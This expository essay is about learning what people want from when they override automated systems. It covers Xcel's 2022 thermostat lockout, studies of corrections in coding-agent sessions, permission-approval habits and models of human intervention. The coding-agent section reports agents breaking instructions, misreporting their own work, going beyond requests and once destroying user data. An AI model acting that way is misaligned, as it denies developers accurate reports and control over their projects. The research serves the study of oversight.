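During Xcel's lockout of August 2022, AC Rewards customers in Colorado still appeared in the data but could not override their thermostats. A power plant unit had gone offline on a day when temperatures reached the 90s Fahrenheit and people were using their air conditioners heavily. Xcel called this an energy emergency.

The 22,000 customers in news reports appear to be everyone enrolled in the programme. 9NEWS's *Xcel took over thermostats of thousands of customers for the first time* puts total enrolment in Colorado at 22,190, about 1.5% of Xcel's customers in the state. The number who tried and failed to lower the temperature was probably smaller, because some homes would have been empty and some residents would have been comfortable.

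The reported temperatures include both setpoints and room temperatures. Denver7 described a thermostat stuck at a setpoint of 78 or 79°F, while other customers complained on social media that their homes had reached 88°F. A room can become much hotter than the setpoint if the air conditioner cannot keep up.

The word "emergency" caused confusion too. Tony Talarico, the customer who spoke to Denver7, associated it with a danger to life, such as a wildfire. The electricity industry defines it more technically. Under Xcel's Minnesota terms, the company could block overrides only after a Level 2 alert from the body that oversees North American grid reliability. Such an alert means a supplier can no longer meet its customers' expected demand. It is unclear from the news reports whether Colorado used the same threshold.

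According to 9NEWS, Xcel had warned that customers might be unable to opt out in rare emergencies. Customers agreed to that exception when they enrolled, but they may not have known about it. When Guidehouse surveyed 54 new participants in 2020, only 10% expected events during the hours stated on the website, and over half expected the temperature to change by 2 or 3°F, when the actual change was 4°F. Many people who misunderstood ordinary events had probably missed the emergency exception too.

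Talarico was at his partner's home and may not have accepted the terms himself. Marketing can add to such misunderstandings. In August 2026, the programme's enrolment page said that Xcel Energy customers could "opt out of any event, any time". If the emergency exception still applies, they can't opt out during emergencies, when they may most want to.

Ordinary events give a rough idea of how many people might have overridden the lockout. In surveys after three events in 2020, 44% of respondents knew about the event, and 44% of those said they had opted out. That is about 20% of all respondents, assuming nobody opted out unknowingly. If the same share of the 22,190 enrolled customers had wanted to opt out in August 2022, there would have been about 4,400 overrides. The real number could have been quite different, since the August event was unusually serious and survey respondents may not be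 typical.

But the record would have shown no overrides whether 400 or 20,000 customers wanted to opt out, so it isn't evidence for or against consent. At most, a customer's earlier enrolment shows consent to the programme as that person understood it.

Complaints are better evidence, because customers could still make them. Fox Business's *Colorado utility company locks 22,000 thermostats in 90 degree weather* reported outrage on social media, where Denver7 found dozens of complaints. These show that some people objected but are a poor guide to how many. Posting a complaint takes more effort than changing a setpoint, and people who thought the lockout was reasonable had little reason to post.

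It would also help to know how many customers left AC Rewards after the lockout. Xcel Energy's *2022 Third Quarter Colorado DSM Roundtable Update* (2022) reported over 6,300 new participants in the first nine months of that year, more than 1,000 of whom joined after the programme began accepting Nest thermostats. The update did not mention the lockout or give a figure for departures, and enrolment can grow quickly even while existing customers leave in protest.

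A low number of departures would not have proved much either. AC Rewards pays its annual credit in October to customers who are still enrolled, so someone who was angry in August had a reason to wait before leaving. A fairer test would compare departures over the following year with those in an ordinary year. The test would be stronger if the thermostats had recorded failed attempts to change the temperature, because Xcel could then have seen whether the people it had blocked were more likely to leave.

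Many customers might still have chosen the lockout if they had known that the alternative was a blackout, which would have left them without any air conditioning. To find out, Xcel could have explained the choice to a random sample of customers and asked which they preferred. It would have needed to be careful about asking whether they had been comfortable, because when Guidehouse surveyed 83 participants on a day without an event, a substantial share still reported a change in comfort. The report gives the share as about 34% in one place and nearly half in another.

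## Corrections in the records of AI coding agents

An AI coding agent uses a large language model to read a software project, edit its files and run commands. Programmers direct the agent, and usually correct it, by typing messages, so the record of a session often contains the request, what the agent did and the complaint that followed. By contrast, when a resident turns up the heating, the log records a number. Researchers already count programmers' complaints as misalignment, and their results show how reliable a count of corrections is when people give their reasons.

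### Counting complaints

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories (a repository holds a project's files and their history). Some developers worked in a code editor, and others used the command line, a text window where people tend to give the agent larger tasks and let it work on its own.

Tang and colleagues define misalignment as a breakdown that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or pushes back. In one session, a developer asked why slide 2 of a presentation was in landscape. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the slides to 4:3. The developer replied that the whole presentation should be 16:9 landscape. The exchange shows that the agent misjudged what the developer wanted. If a thermostat made a similar mistake, its log would show only that somebody had changed the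 setting back.

The researchers had a language model, GPT-5.4, read every session and list possible episodes with supporting quotations. It listed 29,896. In a second pass, the model checked whether the quotations supported each claim and kept 16,118, or 54%. In many of the rejected cases, it had criticised the agent although the developer had not objected. In over a third of them, it had reported that the agent failed to do something that the agent might have done outside the log. Two experts then reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% genuine.

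The result depends heavily on the second pass. When the researchers removed the descriptions of typical errors from its instructions, it kept 74% of the episodes in a test, up from 56%. Of the 30 extra episodes they checked by hand, 27 were false alarms. So even software that can read the whole conversation tends to flag objections that nobody made.

The 93% also means only that an episode fits the researchers' own definition, which covers more than a system having a wrong goal or misunderstanding what someone wants. The table lists the forms they found, each with a rough household equivalent. One episode can take several forms, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

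| What the agent did | Share of episodes | A household equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% | Dropping a temperature that the resident had asked it to keep |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | Treating a guest's visit as a daily routine |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | Showing the heating as on when it is off |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | Aiming for 70°F and overshooting |
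| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | Mistaking an occupied house for an empty one |
| Went beyond the request | 10.20% | Copying one day's change to the whole week |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.87% | Sending the boiler a signal it cannot use |

Misread intentions and overreach fit the narrower meaning of misalignment best. Faulty code and malformed commands are closer to malfunctions. In one session, a developer asked for more thorough tests, and the agent wrote one that expected the wrong year. It had understood the request but carried it out incorrectly.

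Broken constraints are harder to classify. An agent may ignore an instruction because its training favours a different way of working, or because it has lost track of a message from an hour ago. Tang and colleagues attribute 74% of these episodes to a failure to follow instructions, which mostly restates the problem. A developer's written complaint shows what they objected to, but often not why the agent did it. Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause of 27% of all episodes, including nearly half of those with faulty code or misreported work.

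### Who put the mistakes right

Only 1,504 of the episodes (9.33%) had a visible resolution. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back. The developer took over in another 83 cases, and the agent corrected itself in 45.

Some of the nine in ten mistakes with no recorded resolution were probably fixed. Developers are more likely to report a failure than to confirm a success, so after many fixes they probably just moved on to the next task. Similarly, when a thermostat gets the temperature right after an override, the household gives it no further feedback.

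The 91.49% figure is weaker evidence about the agents than it seems, because the definition of an episode nearly guarantees a high figure. An episode counts only if the developer objects, so the researchers would not normally have counted a mistake that an agent noticed and fixed before anyone complained. To learn how often agents correct themselves, they would have to start from a list of mistakes found another way, such as by running tests after every change.

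In most episodes, the developer lost only time and trust. Tang and colleagues found easily reversed damage in 8.44% of episodes and hard-to-reverse damage in just 11. In one of the 11, the agent repeatedly changed the settings of a database of user accounts, and the developer wrote that this had destroyed existing users' data. A simple count of corrections gives that episode the same weight as the one about the slides.

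### Why rates of pushback differ

Part of the evidence for these episodes comes from SWE-chat, a growing public collection of sessions that developers agreed to share. In the first version, released in April 2026, developers interrupted the agent in 5% of interactions and pushed back in 41% of turns, according to Tang and colleagues. (A turn is one message from the developer and the agent's work in response.) Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) have since updated the figures in *SWE-chat* with sessions up to September. Interruptions now occur in 4.5% of turns and pushback in 45.7%, and about half of all turns have one or the other.

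Tang and colleagues found only 0.051 episodes per turn on the command line. The pushback rate is about nine times as high, even though roughly 70% of Tang and colleagues' command-line sessions came from SWE-chat. The two studies count different things. Tang and colleagues treat a series of complaints about the same problem as one episode and discard weakly supported episodes. Baumann and colleagues classify each message separately and count corrections, refusals, reports that something doesn't work, and changes of mind, such as "on second thought, skip the tests".

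A developer may correct an agent because they have changed their mind, just as a resident may turn the heating down because guests have arrived. The agent may have done what the developer wanted at the time. The software that labelled the messages also made mistakes. It agreed with human labels on whether a message was pushback in 79 of 100 test cases.

Pushback is common even when the work goes well. A separate language model rated the success of each SWE-chat session from 0 to 100, and 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50. Many developers had a stable goal and kept asking for precise adjustments, which can be an ordinary way to specify a task gradually. When objections are as routine as thermostat adjustments, one more is weak evidence of misalignment.

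The gap between editors and the command line also depends on whether episodes are counted per turn or per session. Tang and colleagues found 0.132 episodes per turn in editors, about 2.6 times the command-line rate. But the median command-line session had five developer messages, compared with three in an editor. Multiplying the rates by these lengths gives roughly 0.26 episodes per command-line session and 0.40 per editor session, a ratio of about 1.5.

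Although the rate was lower on the command line, damage there was more likely to extend beyond the code and the task at hand, as it would if an agent put the wrong page on a live website. This happened in about 41% of the command-line episodes that caused damage, compared with 16% in editors. Developers who hand over larger tasks have fewer occasions to object, and the agent can do more before they look.

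Episodes per turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Agents may have improved, but the share of command-line sessions also grew over that period, which would lower the average even if no agent improved. After a session with an episode, the probability of an episode in the repository's next session was 52% instead of 34%. The agent may have kept making the same mistake, or the same developer may have been quick to complain.

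### Objections that nobody typed

Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses cases where developers silently reject the agent's work or edit the code themselves, and that it misses some kinds of mistake more than others. A developer can fix a small bug in seconds without commenting, but is more likely to say something when the agent ignores an instruction. Broken constraints may therefore rank first in the table partly because developers complain about them more.

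SWE-chat contains some evidence of these silent rejections. Baumann and colleagues compared every line the agent wrote with what the developer eventually committed (saved to the project's permanent history). In the April release, 44.3% of the lines survived, compared with 59.4% by September. The increase may reflect better agents, but the collection also grew from 205 repositories to 707 and added more kinds of agent.

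In the September data, developers deleted almost 30% of what the agents wrote, which accounted for most of the lines that did not survive. The researchers examined 100 of these deletions by hand, and in 92 the code did not reappear in any form. A deletion isn't always an objection, because some of the code may have been useful at the time, such as a script for finding a bug. But a researcher who read only the messages would not know that developers had deleted so much of the agents' work.

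Code that survives isn't necessarily what the developer would want either. When the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, developers kept 65% of its lines, a larger share than when they split the writing with the agent. Baumann and colleagues note that this could reflect better code or less careful checking. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in those commits, compared with 0.12 in commits written by people alone. Developers who missed a weakness could not object to it, just as the Nest owners did not override cooling they had not noticed in an empty house.

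Evidence from ordinary chatbot conversations suggests that users may not voice most failures. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used a language model to assess 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model labeled about 63% of them as having gone wrong in some way. In 79% of those failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem, in 12% the user gave a clear sign, and the rest were mixed.

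The 79% figure is probably too high for coding sessions. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message, so they had no chance to react to the answer. Among conversations with more than one message, 50% of failures were invisible. Potts and Sudhof also found that newer models failed much less often on a sample of the same requests, and that most of their failures were still invisible. But that sample contained only single messages, and no real users replied to the new models, so it is little help in judging how often people would object to them today.

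### Why experienced users interrupt more

A rise in interruptions can come from a change in how people supervise an agent. In late 2025 and early 2026, when Anthropic collected data on its coding agent, Claude Code, the agent asked for permission before each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users.

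As users gain experience, they trust the agent more but also stop it more often, which suggests that interruptions don't measure only how badly it behaves. Anthropic explains that new users check each action before it happens and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when they see a problem.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent takes a wrong direction in 10 of 100 turns. A new user refuses permission in six of those turns and interrupts in three, missing one. An experienced user who approves everything automatically can only interrupt, and does so in six, missing four. The experienced user interrupts twice as often although the agent is no worse, and objects six times in total rather than nine.

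Supervision is not the only possible explanation. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. They may also have differed from other users from the start. The automatic-approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have supervised the agent differently even in their first week. Following the same people over time would help separate these explanations.

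The reasons for interrupting are mixed too. Anthropic had its own model, Claude, sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In smaller shares, the user had already received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. Interruptions therefore resemble manual thermostat changes, and many have nothing to do with a wrong goal.

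Correcting an agent can be a sign of skill. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) rated users' expertise in about 400,000 sessions, partly by whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round. Novices' sessions ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or above. Because corrections helped determine the rating, this result cannot show that correcting an agent causes success, but it is a reason not to treat a session with many corrections as a failure.

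Novices were also more likely to give up. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions failed without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. A user who leaves after one bad answer adds very little to a count of corrections.

### When approval becomes a habit

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably for harmless commands, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. The approval rate alone therefore cannot show whether users read what they approve.

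Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

These figures suggest that a refusal is much stronger evidence about whether a command is dangerous than an approval is. People approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands and 97% of requests in general, so an approval is about 0.89 times as likely for a dangerous command as for requests in general. If a command has a 10% chance of being dangerous, an approval lowers that only to about 9%. A refusal is about 4.5 times as likely for a dangerous command (13.6% against 3%) and raises the chance to about a third. This rough calculation combines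 testers with ordinary users, and the testers may have been less careful because they weren't working on their own projects.

Anthropic had a reason to stress how poorly people did, because it published these results while replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. But it also found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so people evidently do scrutinise some requests. They may pay more attention to plans because they see them less often, or because they expect to have an opinion about them.

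### What carries over to homes

Habitual approval also happens in homes. If a Nest asks about each schedule change, an owner who has approved 40 sensible suggestions may not read the next one. A manufacturer that treated every approval as a sign that the resident wanted the change could end up with a schedule that nobody had deliberately chosen.

The effect of supervision should carry over to thermostats as well. If that owner switches to automatic changes, the software will no longer ask first, and any objections will appear as overrides. The override count would rise that day even if the suggestions were as good as before. Comparisons between households with different settings would have the same problem, so researchers need to record whether a thermostat asks before it acts.

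The correction rates themselves do not carry over to home automation. A developer has just asked for something and is usually there to see the answer, so they can object at nearly every turn, whereas a thermostat may act while the residents are asleep or out. Developers also build up a request over several messages, which makes correction part of the work, while most residents want to think about the heating as little as possible. A coding session normally has one person giving instructions, but a thermostat may receive them from a whole family with no way to tell them apart.

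The main thing missing from home automation records is a written instruction. In a coding agent's log, researchers can recognise a broken constraint because the developer stated it earlier. The closest equivalent in a home is a temperature that someone set by hand. Researchers could count only the overrides that restore such a setting after the software has changed it, say within the same evening. That would include the Michigan designer whose Nest would not stay at 75°F, and exclude most overrides caused by guests, fevers or changes of mind. It would also miss every resident who had never set a temperature, so it would work better as a list of clear cases than as a measure of how common misalignment is.

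## Inferring what a person wants from when and how they intervene

Residents don't explain their thermostat overrides, so software that learns from them has to assume something about how people's wishes lead them to intervene. Robotics researchers have expressed such assumptions as formulas, mostly for people who watch a robot work and take over when it goes wrong. The same formulas fit thermostats reasonably well and help show what an override can reveal about a resident.

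### When people step in

Suppose a room is colder than the resident likes. Putting up with it costs comfort, and changing it costs effort. In a simple model, the resident acts when the lost comfort outweighs the effort, give or take some randomness:

P(intervene) = Φ((loss − c) / σ)

P(intervene) is the probability that the resident overrides the thermostat on a given occasion, such as one evening. The *loss* is how much worse the system's action is for the resident than the one they would have chosen. The effort of intervening, c, is measured in the same units as the loss. The noise, σ (sigma), is how much the resident's readiness to act varies for reasons outside the model, such as mood or a thick jumper. Φ (phi) is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84%, Φ(−1) is 16% and Φ(−2) is about 2%.

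Suppose, with invented numbers, that each degree Celsius below the temperature the resident wants counts as one unit of loss, and that c is 1.5 and σ is 0.5. If the room is 1°C too cold, the chance of an override is Φ((1 − 1.5) / 0.5) = Φ(−1), or 16%. At 2°C too cold, it is Φ(1), or 84%. If the phone app then stops working and the resident has to walk to a cold hallway, raising c to 2.5, the chance of an override at 2°C too cold falls from 84% to 16%, although the resident still wants the same temperature.

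*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) uses a model of this kind to train robots. Its loss is the difference between the value of what the person would do in the robot's place and the value the person expects from the robot's next action. Someone who sees a robot moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a worktop will probably step in, because they expect it to break the jar. They are less likely to step in if the jar is plastic, because the same movement would do less harm.

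The person must decide before seeing what the robot does, so they have to rely on a prediction. Predictions matter in homes too, because Kane and Sharma found that people sometimes change a setpoint before the room has had time to warm or cool. If a resident overrides a lower setpoint this way in a well-insulated house that would have stayed warm until bedtime anyway, they predicted wrongly, and the lower setpoint may have been fine. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people predict the robot accurately, and they acknowledge this as a limitation.

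The software infers a person's wishes, and their expectations about the robot, by finding those that make the person's recorded interventions and periods of inaction most probable. In a ten-person study, the resulting model predicted interventions better than an ordinary neural network did.

The model takes into account only the present moment, though people may wait to see whether a robot recovers. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) also uses the period before an intervention. One version of the method assumes that the person likes the robot's behaviour less and less until they step in. Another assumes that the behaviour improves and then gets worse. If a house cools all evening until someone turns up the heating, the first version would rate the house at nine o'clock as better than at half past nine.

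In all these models, only the difference between the loss and c affects the result, so a resident who is 2°C too cold and finds overriding hard (c = 2) behaves like one who is 1°C too cold and finds it easy (c = 1). Korkmaz and Bıyık chose c and σ by hand for each task. A thermostat maker could hardly do the same for every household, because the effort of overriding depends on whether the resident is on the sofa with a phone or already in bed.

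### Interventions as choices among options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a more general model that covers many other kinds of behaviour. They treat whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options, and assume that people tend to choose options with a higher reward:

P(choice) = exp(β × reward of that choice) / sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

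Here exp is the exponential function, and β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high β they almost always choose the best. Often the options are only implicit. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the robot can compare what it was about to do with stopping where it was, and treat the second as the one the person preferred. (This case comes from the off-switch game, a model of whether a robot should let a person switch it off.)

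In the earlier thermostat example, the software lowers the heating to 18°C at ten in the evening, and the resident can leave it alone or turn it back to 21°C. If a resident who cares most about comfort values turning it back 2 units more than leaving it, and one who cares most about saving energy values it 1 unit less, then with β = 1 the first resident turns it back 88% of the time and the second 27%. If the software assumed it was serving the second, the override is evidence of misalignment, with a likelihood ratio of 88/27, or about 3.3. With a more erratic resident (β = 0.2), the figures are 60% and 45%, and the ratio is only 1.3.

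With two options, this formula gives almost the same S-shaped curve as the intervention model, with β corresponding to 1/σ. One can include effort by subtracting it from the reward of any option that requires it.

Inferring what a person wants from their choices depends on correctly identifying the options they had. Customers in Xcel's lockout, for example, had only one option. A resident who doesn't know about a feature can't have rejected it. Jeon and colleagues warn that when nobody has stated the options, software may use the wrong set and infer what the person wants less accurately.

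A system could learn from the type of intervention a person chooses. When someone switches a robot off instead of nudging it in a better direction, that suggests a nudge would not have been enough. By the same reasoning, switching off Auto-Away is a stronger objection than pressing the thermostat to show that someone is home, but only if the resident knew about both options.

The formula can also cover some workarounds. Jeon and colleagues describe a robot that finds an untrodden carpet and infers that people have avoided walking on it. Similarly, a portable heater beside a desk is evidence that the room has been too cold for somebody, even if the thermostat's record contains no overrides.

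### What it means when nobody intervenes

In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues trained a small self-driving car partly on the moments when its supervisor did nothing. They assume that the supervisor considers some actions good enough, leaves the car alone while it takes only those actions, and takes over as soon as it doesn't. This is roughly the intervention model without the noise. The software labels most of the driving before a takeover as good enough and the last stretch as bad, and treats the supervisor's steering as better than the alternatives.

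If a resident leaves the thermostat alone at 20, 21 and 22°C, the software can infer that all three are good enough, but not which one the resident likes best. It still learns more than it could from overrides alone. When Spencer and colleagues trained a car only on the moments when a human took over, it learned to swerve out of trouble instead of avoiding it.

Deciding which period before an override to label as bad is harder in a house than in a car. Spencer and colleagues chose the 15 steps before each takeover because the car planned 15 steps ahead. If a resident comes home at six and turns up the heating at ten past, the house was cold for hours before six, but nobody was there to mind. Labelling those hours as bad would teach the thermostat to heat an empty house.

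Doing nothing is informative only if the person would have acted had something been wrong. Suppose a room starts out equally likely to be at the right temperature or 2°C too cold. The table uses the intervention model with σ = 0.5 throughout and c = 1.5 in every row except the fourth. The model predicts almost no overrides when the temperature is right.

| Situation | Chance of an evening without an override if the room is too cold | Chance that the room is too cold after ten such evenings |
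|---|---|---|
| The resident always notices | 16% | Almost zero |
| The resident notices on half of evenings | 58% | 0.4% |
| The resident notices on one evening in ten | 92% | 29% |
| The resident always notices, but overriding takes more effort (c = 3) | 98% | 44% |
| Nobody is home | 100% | 50% |

Even the 29% is probably too low, because it assumes that the resident has an independent one-in-ten chance of noticing each evening. Attention doesn't usually work like that, and many of the Nest owners had stopped looking at their schedules altogether. If one resident in ten always notices and the rest never do, ten evenings without an override lower the chance that the room is too cold only from 50% to 47%. More evenings would barely change that estimate, because the remaining doubt is about whether the resident ever pays attention.

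Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that supervision requires alertness, and that their method works when the supervisor is consistent. In simulations, they also varied how readily the supervisor intervened. When the supervisor rarely intervened, the car had too little to learn from. A supervisor who intervened constantly did much more of the driving and kept the car out of the varied situations that would have taught it more.

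### Two homes with the same record

Suppose resident A wants a room at 21°C (70°F) and tolerates one degree below that, while resident B wants 22°C (72°F) and tolerates two degrees below. One evening both rooms cool to 20°C (68°F), and both residents set their thermostats to 22°C, so the two records are identical.

The timing alone could never separate them. If we treat the tolerance as c and write T for the room temperature, then for T up to 21°C:

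A: loss − c = (21 − T) − 1 = 20 − T

B: loss − c = (22 − T) − 2 = 20 − T

With the same noise, A and B are equally likely to intervene at each of these temperatures. A thousand evenings of timing data would show that both start to object around 20°C, but wouldn't show what either wants.

The temperature a person enters may not be the one they want. B enters 22°C because B wants 22°C. A enters a higher temperature than A wants, intending to turn it down later, because A holds the valve theory, the mistaken belief that a higher setting heats a room faster.

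The term comes from the anthropologist Willett Kempton, who interviewed Michigan residents about their heating for *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (1986). One of them, Bill, compared the thermostat to a car's accelerator, because he thought turning it up further made more heat come out. When he was cold, he might turn it up high for a while and then down again. The competing feedback theory, which is closer to how most thermostats work, is that a higher setting makes the heating run for longer but no harder.

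Of the 12 people in Kempton's most detailed interviews, two held the full valve theory and at least three more held part of it. In a Welsh study that Kempton cites, 62% of the residents interviewed in 38 new houses thought a cold house would warm up faster with the thermostat turned all the way up. From these results and a survey of students, Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the theory. The samples were small and are now about 40 years old, but they suggest that people like A are common enough for a thermostat maker to worry about.

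Even if we know a resident's theory, we can't predict from it what they will do. Bill also felt that turning the heating up high was "sinful", and that he ought to choose the temperature he would eventually want and put up with the cold until the house reached it. On a day when he followed his conscience, the temperature he entered would have been a good guide to the one he wanted.

A temporarily high setting can make sense. Kempton points out that someone who comes into a cold house won't feel warm as soon as the air reaches the right temperature, because their clothes, the walls and the furniture are still cold. A third resident, C, might understand the heating well and still choose 22°C for the first hour. C would then behave like A, but for a different reason. This doesn't matter for choosing a long-term temperature, since both want 21°C.

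What the person does next can help to distinguish A from B. Suppose that once the room reaches 22°C, A turns the thermostat down on 60% of evenings and B on 10%. If the two were equally likely to start with, one evening when the person turns it down raises the probability of A to 86%. One evening when they don't lowers it to 31%, and three in a row lower it to 8%. Leaving the thermostat alone is weaker evidence because people who mean to turn the heating down often forget.

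Frequent adjustments are a less reliable clue. Kempton also examined thermostat records from two New Jersey homes. In one, the setting changed mainly at times when people wake up, go out or eat. In the other, someone changed it at least hourly whenever the residents were probably awake, and the settings ranged from 61°F to 85°F over two years. Kempton thought the second household held the valve theory but had not interviewed either household, and noted that an argument over the temperature could also explain the changes.

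If the software mistakes B for A and holds the room at 21°C, B is a degree too cold but within tolerance. With σ = 0.5, B would override on only about 2% of evenings. The mistake could last for years and barely show in the record, so the software would do better to ask.

Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, propose a way to decide when a question is worth the interruption. Their software estimates how much an answer would improve its actions, and asks the question when that gain exceeds a chosen threshold. Suppose the resident is equally likely, by the software's estimate, to want 21°C or 22°C. Whichever it chooses, it will be wrong by half a degree on average. A truthful answer would remove that error, so the question is worth half a degree every evening. If the software already gives one of the two temperatures a 95% probability, the question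 is worth only a twentieth of a degree.

The wording of the question matters too. If the thermostat asks what to set it to, A may well say 22°C, for the same mistaken reason as before. A better question is how warm the room should be in an hour. Asking people to explain how their heating works is less reliable, because many don't trust their own explanations. Bill called himself ignorant about thermostats, but when Kempton asked him to explain them by describing how he used his own, he gave a detailed account of how they worked.

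### Why behaviour alone is not enough

In the example, A's later behaviour helped because we assumed that a person who is too warm tends to turn the heating down. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that some such assumption is unavoidable. Knowing what a person would do in every possible situation would not be enough to work out what they want.

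They divide a person into two parts: a reward function, and a *planner* that turns it into behaviour and includes the person's skill, false beliefs and bad habits. In A, the reward function favours 21°C and the planner includes the valve theory, while in B, the reward function favours 22°C and the planner doesn't include the theory. An observer sees only the behaviour the two parts produce together.

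It is easy to show that the behaviour is compatible with any reward function at all. Choose whichever one you like, and combine it with a planner that ignores it and simply does what the person does. This sounds like a cheat, and the natural response is to prefer simpler explanations, as scientists usually do. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity doesn't rule out the silly explanations. In terms of a thermostat, they include these:

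- The resident wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
- The resident wants to perform exactly the actions they perform, and always does what they want.
- The resident wants to avoid exactly the actions they perform, and always does the worst thing possible.

If an explanation's simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, all of these are about as simple as an explanation can be. Each needs little more than a description of the behaviour, which every explanation has to reproduce.

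A sensible explanation can be reversed in the same way. Suppose a resident wants to be warm and mostly succeeds. Reversing both the goal and the skill gives a resident who wants to be cold but is so bad at it that they mostly end up warm. This second explanation predicts exactly the same behaviour and is almost as simple, since it only adds two minus signs.

A realistic description of a person also has to be complicated, because it must specify how strong each of that person's biases is and in which situations. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect the true explanation to be more complicated than the silly ones, so a rule that favours simplicity would tend to reject it. They prove that the silly explanations are simple, provided that the programming language is reasonable. That the true explanation is more complicated is a conjecture, which they support with informal arguments. They also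 find that the problem remains under other measures of simplicity, such as one that includes a program's running time.

People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and often reach the same conclusions. Behaviour alone can't justify those judgements, so people must share some assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and suggest building a small number of them into software.

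For a thermostat, some of these assumptions are hardly controversial. People usually know when they are cold, and they rarely make themselves uncomfortable on purpose. A designer can safely assume that a resident who turns up the heating every evening doesn't want the house cold.

Inference is harder when several explanations are believable. The Californians in the trial by Brandon and colleagues kept turning the heating above the temperatures they had scheduled. If those overrides were lapses, a helpful thermostat might discourage them, but if the schedule was a bad guess, a helpful thermostat would raise the scheduled temperatures. Both explanations are fairly simple and fit the log. Economists who treat overrides as non-compliance have in effect assumed that they are lapses.

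Knowing how a person reached a decision can help us infer what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. These aims are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. If we knew whether she had been studying the cards or Bob's face, we could guess which aim she had.

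Asking residents for their reasons, as Pathak and colleagues did, provides this kind of evidence. But interpreting the answers also requires assuming, for example, that people are honest and remember why they acted.

### When the real reason is not among the hypotheses

So far, one of the software's possible explanations has been right. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when none of them is. In one example, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee, and a person pushes the arm to keep the cup upright. The robot's software doesn't represent the cup's angle and can interpret the push only as a preference about the arm's height above the table. The push also changes the arm's height, so the software learns a height preference that the person doesn't have.

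A thermostat that considers only temperatures could misread why a resident overrides it. Suppose a resident turns the heating off whenever the fan's noise wakes the baby. The software would treat each override as a request for a cooler room, and the baby would end up cold.

Bobu and colleagues estimate β from the corrections instead of fixing it in advance. If one of the software's hypotheses is right, the person's behaviour should look fairly sensible under it, and the estimated β will be high. If the behaviour seems almost random under every hypothesis, the person's real reason is probably not among them, and the software learns less from the correction, or nothing. In a 12-person study, this method reduced unintended learning when the robot lacked the relevant concept.

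Suppose, for example, that each time a resident adjusts the thermostat, moving towards their preferred temperature is worth 1 unit more than moving away from it. If the best-fitting preferred temperature correctly predicts the direction of 9 changes out of 10, the most likely value of β is ln(9/1), or about 2.2. If it predicts only 5 out of 10, the value is ln(5/5), or 0, and the hypothesis does no better than a coin toss. In the home with the noisy fan, the resident would turn the heating off whether the room was cold or warm, so β would be low.

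This method can fail when the real reason tends to coincide with one in the software's model. Bobu and colleagues asked people to guide the arm so that the coffee stayed away from their bodies. Some of their paths also happened to avoid a laptop on the table, and the software assigned a high probability to the laptop being the reason. Other people's paths passed close to the laptop, which exposed the mistake. Similarly, a resident who lowers the blinds at five every afternoon for privacy may appear to be avoiding the sun. The mistake could be detected in December, when the resident lowers them after dark.

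It is especially hard to detect from corrections that flexible software is missing something, because the software can fit almost any correction. A thermostat that can store a separate preferred temperature for each hour of the week has 168 numbers to adjust. If a resident lowers the temperature for a guest at four on a Thursday, the thermostat can fit that change perfectly by storing a lower preferred temperature for that hour of every week. This may partly explain why some Nest thermostats seemed to memorise every adjustment their owners made. Bobu and colleagues say that such software needs many more corrections, in varied circumstances, before it can detect that something is missing.

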